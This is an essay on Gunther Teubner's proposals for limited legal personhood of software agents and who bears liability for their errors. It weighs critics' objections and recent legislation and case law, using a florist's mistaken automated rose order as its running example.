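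Teubner thinks lawyers must either treat electronic agents as capable of intention, as they treat companies, or say that computers have no intentions because they only follow instructions. But legislators can also stop requiring an intention for each contract without ascribing one to the software, as section 14 does. The Act's reference to the electronic agents' "actions" is better evidence for Teubner. An employee's acts also bind an employer, and the employee is still an actor. But the employee is a legal person for other reasons, and section 14 gives the program no comparable status.

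The dilemma arises again when something goes wrong, because rules on fraud and mistake depend on what a party believed. Teubner reports that German courts let a seller withdraw from a contract when software had transmitted a declaration wrongly, but not when it had miscalculated. He cites a commentator who could find no evident reason for the difference. Asking whether the program "was mistaken" does not settle who should bear the risk of each kind of error.

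German courts have also extended attribution far without creating any new person. Gruber (2014), in *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects in Electronic Commerce*, discusses a 2009 case about a man whose wife used his eBay account to offer a necklace described as "Cartier" style. He had kept his login details in a desk that she could open. The Federal Court of Justice treated him as if he had acted himself, because other traders need to know whom they are dealing with. Gruber sees the actors in electronic commerce more and more as ensembles of people and things. The court attached the act to an account, much as Teubner's theory would predict, but held the human account holder liable rather than the ensemble.

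### Different persons in law, the economy and politics

Latour tends to imagine a single collective, in which scientists, politicians and other professions jointly examine new candidates and decide which to admit. Teubner sees no such body. Law, the economy and politics each admit actors on their own conditions, so an entity may be an actor in one but not in another. Social movements act in politics without being legal persons, and courts grant constitutional rights to firms that many economists do not regard as actors.

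Teubner had laid the basis for this in his 2000 article with Hutter. The economy constructs *homo oeconomicus*, a person with ordered preferences, and economists calculate what follows from these without judging them. Law constructs *homo juridicus*, who brings claims about what others ought to do and interests that deserve protection. When the florist sues over wilted roses, she counts as a buyer with a price limit in the market and as a claimant with a right to sound goods in court. Each construct lets its system take in a different part of what she wants.

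A trading program fits the first role much more easily than the second. Its operators can give it something that works as a set of preferences, and automated trading had already moved financial markets by the time Teubner wrote. He expected software agents to enter some markets and perhaps the courts, but probably not politics, and still less morality or religion. Lawyers could divide legal status into parts and grant a capacity to act for one purpose only. In 2018 he proposed three such statuses for software.

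This view is more realistic than Latour's, and it removes the worry that a program able to make contracts must also have a vote. But the divisions are less stable than Teubner suggests. In 2010 the United States Supreme Court relied on freedom of speech to strike down limits on companies' independent spending in elections. Teubner expects each system to translate outside demands into its own terms, and the court did so by treating the matter as one of constitutional rights. But the companies still gained political influence through a status that lawyers had designed mainly for business.

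### Why animals and software need different treatment

Teubner brings animals and software agents into law by the same techniques, such as legal personality and the right to take part in proceedings, but for opposite purposes. He describes animal rights as bringing animals into human society to defend them against it. Gruber helps to explain the difference with the jurist Eugen Ehrlich's distinction between two elements of legal capacity, the ability to enter into legal relations and the enjoyment of legal protection. A hen in a battery cage has no use for the ability to make contracts, but she can suffer, and an association that sues on her behalf may get her out of the cage.

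If the wholesaler's program needs any of the elements, it needs the first, because its users want it to sell roses. Teubner calls such agents "aggressive new action centers" and reverses who needs protection: "It is society that needs to defend itself against the new actors." He ends the lecture by asking whether people will be able to regain control of the transactions that software agents run.

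## Whether software agents need a limited legal status

Teubner wants to give software agents a legal status to protect society from them. He starts from a gap in liability law. If the law recognises only people and organisations as actors, a business can hand a task to software and owe nothing when the software makes a mistake, as long as its own staff took proper care. If the law also counts the program as an actor, the program's error can be a breach of duty for which the business must pay.

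In *Digital Personhood?*, Teubner (2018) matched three risks with three legal statuses. The autonomy risk arises when a single program makes decisions that nobody can predict. Teubner would treat that program as a representative with only the legal capacity the role requires. The association risk arises when people and software work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. The program would then be a member of a human-machine association, the legal version of the hybrid. The network risk arises when many programs react to one another. Each program would then be only one element of a risk pool, a set of activities that the law makes jointly liable.

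German law already recognizes limited status of this kind. An unborn child, for example, can inherit but cannot yet own or owe anything else. In *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, Schirmer (2019) proposes such partial legal capacity (*Teilrechtsfähigkeit*) as a "halfway" status for autonomous systems.

The law would still need a test for when a program stops being a tool. Teubner (2019), in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, suggested "decision under uncertainty". The program must have to choose between alternatives by weighing several criteria, and its programmer must be unable to predict or explain the result, so that correction is possible only afterwards. Intelligence, feelings and self-awareness are irrelevant to this test. The requirement about explanation is awkward because, if researchers learned to explain a program's choices, the program would lose its status without having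 changed, and the people it harmed might lose a claim.

### One ruinous order

Suppose the florist hires a buying service whose program orders stock in her name. She normally spends about €400 a week. The program treats a burst of online searches for a film about roses as local demand and orders 40,000 white roses from the wholesaler at 90 cents each. The bill is €36,000, and most of the roses will wilt before she can sell them. The service can show that its staff chose, tested and supervised the program with care.

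According to Teubner, most German private lawyers treat the program as a tool. On that view, its order is legally a declaration by the service on the florist's behalf, so she has bought the roses and owes the wholesaler €36,000. She bears the loss and cannot recover it from the service, because a tool cannot breach a duty and the staff did not breach one.

If the program has Teubner's first status, it makes the declaration itself, in the florist's name. She still owes the wholesaler €36,000, but she now has a claim against the service if a careful buyer would not have placed the order. The program itself pays nothing. Section 278 of the German Civil Code makes a business liable for the faults of those it uses to perform its contracts, and Teubner wants the program to count as such a helper. His main argument is equal treatment, since the service would have had to pay if a human buyer had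 made the same mistake.

The second status applies if the same order came about differently. Each morning the florist corrected the sales forecast, an employee of the service changed the list of suppliers, and the program revised its plan in response, until nobody could tell whose contribution led to the order for 40,000 roses. Teubner proposed in 2018 that the association of all three should be the buyer. It would owe the wholesaler the price and be liable as a whole for the mistake, so no court would have to divide the liability among the three. But the association would have no bank account from which to pay the wholesaler.

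The third status would matter if several hundred shops used such programs, which responded to one another's orders and to the growers' selling programs. Each program could work as its maker intended, yet overnight they could together drive up the price of white roses and order far more than the shops could sell. Teubner thinks looking for a responsible actor is pointless here. He thinks the law should draw a boundary around the problem and make everyone inside it a compulsory member of a pool that pays for unlawful damage. Because the pool replaces only the search for a wrongdoer, the florist would presumably still owe the wholesaler under the contract of sale and would seek compensation from the pool.

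### Who pays in the later version

Teubner developed the proposal with Anna Beckers, a private-law scholar at Maastricht, in *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A German edition, *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, followed in 2024. Beckers and Teubner restate the book's main argument in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* (2023) and say who pays in each case.

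For a program that acts as an assistant, only the user or operator who delegated the task pays. For a hybrid, the producer usually pays first and then recovers from the other participants according to how much each benefits from the association and controls it. For interconnected programs, an industry fund pays. A regulator runs the fund, collects contributions by market share, and can order firms to slow down or shut off dangerous systems.

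Beckers and Teubner also proposed fewer new legal persons. In 2018 Teubner had written that all three solutions give limited personhood to an actant, a hybrid or a pool. By 2023 only the digital assistant received it. Beckers and Teubner mention personhood for the hybrid as a future possibility, but for now they prefer to treat the program as one node in a network whose members share liability. This gives the wholesaler someone solvent to claim against, but the florist, who is both a member of the network and its victim, may have to bear part of the loss.

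Making only the operator pay is also open to question. Beckers and Teubner argue that the operator took on the risk of the program's decisions by choosing to delegate, while product liability still covers faults in programming and manufacture. But a small firm that rents a program can hardly test it, and the supplier may be able to change it overnight.

In Beckers and Teubner's leading example, a broker's liability depends on whether a trading program acted wrongly. A Hong Kong investor sued an investment broker for $23 million over losses made by a trading computer called K1. On one day in February 2018, K1 lost more than $20 million of his money through a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell once a price falls to a set level. Beckers and Teubner treat the order as an unlawful decision by the algorithm, for which the broker would be liable, but they don't explain what was unlawful about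 it. Investors use such orders to limit their losses, and a human broker who loses a client's money has not necessarily breached a duty. Limited personhood does not settle the case without a standard for what a competent program should have done.

### Whether liability rules are enough

The legal theorist Marietta Auer argued in an online debate that followed Teubner's 2019 article that the new status is neither necessary nor suitable (Auer 2019, *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*). Product liability already deals with goods that many people make together, and it does so without turning them into a new legal person. Courts could respond to autonomous software in the same way, by raising the standard of care or changing who has to prove what.

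Auer also denies that every uncompensated loss is a gap. Private law normally leaves accidental losses with the people who suffer them, because people could hardly do anything if they had to pay for all the harm they caused without fault. If hail ruins the florist's roses, nobody owes her anything, and Auer would say that some losses caused by software are accidents too.

Teubner's argument from equal treatment is a good answer to this in the florist's case. The service took on the job of buying for her, saved a salary by using software and would have been liable for an employee's mistake. Her loss looks more like the result of poor service than bad luck. But the argument supports a rule about who pays, which a legislature could adopt in a single sentence: anyone who performs a contract through software is liable for its errors as for an employee's. The florist would then recover her €36,000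 without a court having to decide whether the program was a person.

Teubner maintains that a helper under section 278 must have legal capacity, so the program needs at least a little of it. This requirement depends on how lawyers read the present Code, and courts could apply the section to programs by analogy. In *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, Pagallo (2018) criticizes scholars and policymakers for often confusing legal agenthood with legal personhood. Teubner's digital assistant has no property or rights of its own, so it seems to need only legal agenthood.

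A simpler alternative is strict liability, under which whoever uses a dangerous thing pays for the harm it does, even without fault. Teubner rejects it because it was designed for things that are dangerous but lawful to use, such as a hazardous installation, and applies whether or not anyone acted wrongfully. With software agents, liability often depends on whether the decision was wrongful, for example when a program breaks competition law or damages someone's reputation. Existing strict liability rules also usually exclude purely financial losses like the florist's. Beckers and Teubner argue that a new rule including them would cover too much, because a broker would have to compensate every loss on every trade.

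This is a strong objection to strict liability for financial losses, since buying roses that later fall in price is not a wrong. It is much weaker for physical injury, because someone knocked down by a delivery robot has little interest in whether the robot's decision was defensible. In any case, liability for wrongful decisions can exclude losses from lawful decisions that turn out badly without giving the program a legal status.

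### Intention and deterrence

Auer's second objection is that software lacks awareness. A human representative makes their own declaration, and German law traditionally requires them to be aware that they are making one. Teubner replies that the Federal Court of Justice no longer treats this awareness as a psychological fact. The court asks whether others could reasonably take the conduct as a binding declaration, and whether the person could have realised this with due care. Teubner thinks programmers can build knowledge of such social norms into software.

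Auer compares this reasoning to Baron Münchhausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Even an objective test needs a social norm under which others understand the program's output as the program's own declaration, and she sees no such norm. The example of the florist's wholesaler supports her view, because the wholesaler received an order from a flower shop and will bill the shop.

She also argues that agency law exists largely to control representatives who exceed their powers. The threat of personal liability deters them, but it cannot deter a program. In her view, the service should simply program a limit if the florist wants no orders above €1,000. That works for a fixed limit and would have prevented the €36,000 order. It helps less with an instruction to buy sensibly, which nobody can write down as a complete rule. Liability also matters mainly as a deterrent to the service.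 An employer who has to pay for employees' mistakes trains and supervises them better, and a service that has to pay for its program's mistakes has similar reasons to test it. Because liability can work by deterring the service, the program doesn't need to respond to threats or be a person.

Some German lawyers go further and argue that any legal status for software would violate human dignity. Teubner answers that if delegating decisions to algorithms is unconstitutional, the state should forbid it instead of allowing it and pretending that people still decide. Auer, who opposes his proposal, sees nothing to forbid because she thinks only humans make autonomous decisions in the legal sense. Giving a program authority to bind the florist does not diminish anyone's dignity, and the proposal does not grant the program any dignity that could compete with theirs.

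The sociologist of law Alfons Bora sided with Teubner in *Kommunikationsadressen als digitale Rechtssubjekte* (2019). He argues that communication itself creates the addresses to which people attribute messages, partly through words such as "I" and "you", whose reference changes with the speaker. A program can be such an address if it takes turns in a conversation and the reference of these words shifts with each turn. This describes well how people talk with software, but chatbots now say "I" in almost every conversation, so a court cannot use the test to decide which of them should have a legal status. Bora leaves that choice to lawyers. He also doubts that "action" is the right word for what happens in computer networks, where he thinks the law has to construct its own points of attribution.

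### The people inside a company

The law treats companies as persons even though they, like software agents, cannot feel a threat. Eric Orts, a professor at the Wharton School, thinks the comparison fails because companies consist at least partly of living people, while AI consists of the processed residue of what people communicated in the past (*People and Persons*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). He would make AI's producers and users share strict liability, which the common law already imposes on keepers of dangerous animals, perhaps with compulsory insurance and a review before release.

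Teubner could reply that a corporation is itself a series of messages. In 2019 he described software agents as flows of information and argued that in both cases society attributes the capacity to act to a process. But even if he is right about what a company consists of, its directors can go to prison, its employees can refuse an order, and its shareholders lose money when it pays damages. The law acts on the company through these people. The parties around the buying program are the florist and the service, and the law can already act on them.

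Orts's distinction works less well as a general test. He favours legal personality for rivers, forests and old trees, none of which contain people. He follows the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1926 that "person" in law could simply mean a unit with rights and duties. His objection to legal personality for AI therefore has to rest on what the status would achieve, and he sees less reason to protect a program than a forest. Teubner does not propose to protect programs, so the two disagree mainly about whether strict liability would protect everyone else better than a limited legal status would.

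*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) is closer to Teubner in treating limited personhood as a tool for closing responsibility gaps. But its precautionary argument also relies on uncertainty about whether AI is conscious, a question Teubner's criteria leave out.

### Why Teubner stops short of full personhood

A program with full legal personality could own property, make contracts for itself and pay its own debts. Beckers and Teubner think this makes sense only for software that pursues its own economic interests, and today's agents work for someone else. Making such a program liable would also compensate nobody unless it had money. If the buying service put its program into an "electronic person" with €100 in the bank, the florist could recover at most €100.

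Teubner (2024), in *My Numerous Detours*, calls full personhood for algorithms premature. He says it might become necessary once new social institutions treat them as members of society, with the ability to communicate and corresponding responsibilities. He does not describe what this would look like. One possibility is a program that trades flowers on its own account, keeps its profits and has suppliers who expect payment only from it.

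On this account, law should wait until society has produced the actor. But Teubner also writes in the same essay that private law will have to invent new collective subjects "by its own authority" and give rights and duties to entities that have never been social actors. He tries to reconcile these claims by describing law as a midwife that should tie new legal subjects to processes of self-organisation that have already begun.

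That works better for some of his statuses than for others. Businesses already delegate purchases to software, so a digital representative has some basis in practice. A risk pool needs no such basis, because it spreads losses as a compulsory insurance scheme does, and nobody has to believe that the pool has acted. The hybrid is the difficult case, because Teubner wanted the law to treat it as having acted, although its trading partners do not recognise it as a unit. The 2023 decision to withhold personhood from hybrids for now fits his principle better than the 2018 proposal did.

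Waiting for social practice to develop before changing the law has a further problem, since the practice often depends on the law. Few suppliers would give credit to a program if no court would enforce the debt against it, so the institutions Teubner is waiting for may never appear unless the law changes first. Whether it should is a political choice about who ought to bear the risk, and that choice cannot be derived from his sociology.

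### How legislatures and courts treat AI personhood

Beckers and Teubner believe that courts can grant programs limited legal subjectivity without waiting for a statute, as they have done with some human associations. In 2001, for example, Germany's Federal Court of Justice recognised that an ordinary civil-law partnership can have its own rights and duties, although the Civil Code did not say so. But such partnerships already had members, assets and business partners who dealt with them as single entities.

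Teubner also co-wrote a more cautious assessment with Novelli, Floridi and Sartor. *AI as Legal Persons* (2024) finds that regulation, especially in the European Union, generally resists personhood for AI, and that courts are unlikely to grant it without explicit legislation, though it notes that some authors think courts could act by themselves. AI systems would first have to earn acceptance by taking part in "socio-digital institutions" over a long period. An abstract that lists only Novelli, Floridi and Sartor refers more loosely to "sustained social participation" and omits the remark about courts acting by themselves. According to the version published in the *Journal of Law and Society* in 2025, lasting change depends on several forces, including precedents and the consistency of rules on data protection, agency, liability and cybersecurity.

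Legislatures have mostly moved away from the idea of a limited legal status for software agents. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but in 2020 it stated that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its duties on the companies and people who supply and use AI. Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI.

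Courts have considered the question mainly in patent cases. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit in 2022 and the UK Supreme Court in 2023 both held that an AI system cannot be an inventor under their patent statutes. Those rulings don't decide whether a program could represent a buyer. A small Canadian case comes closer. In 2024 a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about fares brought a claim before a British Columbia tribunal. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

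In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal decided a case similar to the florist's order. Trading programs on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine had concluded sales at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed them. The majority held that the sales were binding. To decide whether a mistake could undo them, it considered what the programmer had known, and it stressed that the programs always gave the same output for the same input. That reasoning is harder to apply to software whose programmer could not have foreseen the trade.

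European product liability law is extending to software without creating a new legal person. A 2024 directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. The florist could not claim her €36,000 under the directive because it is a purely financial business loss.
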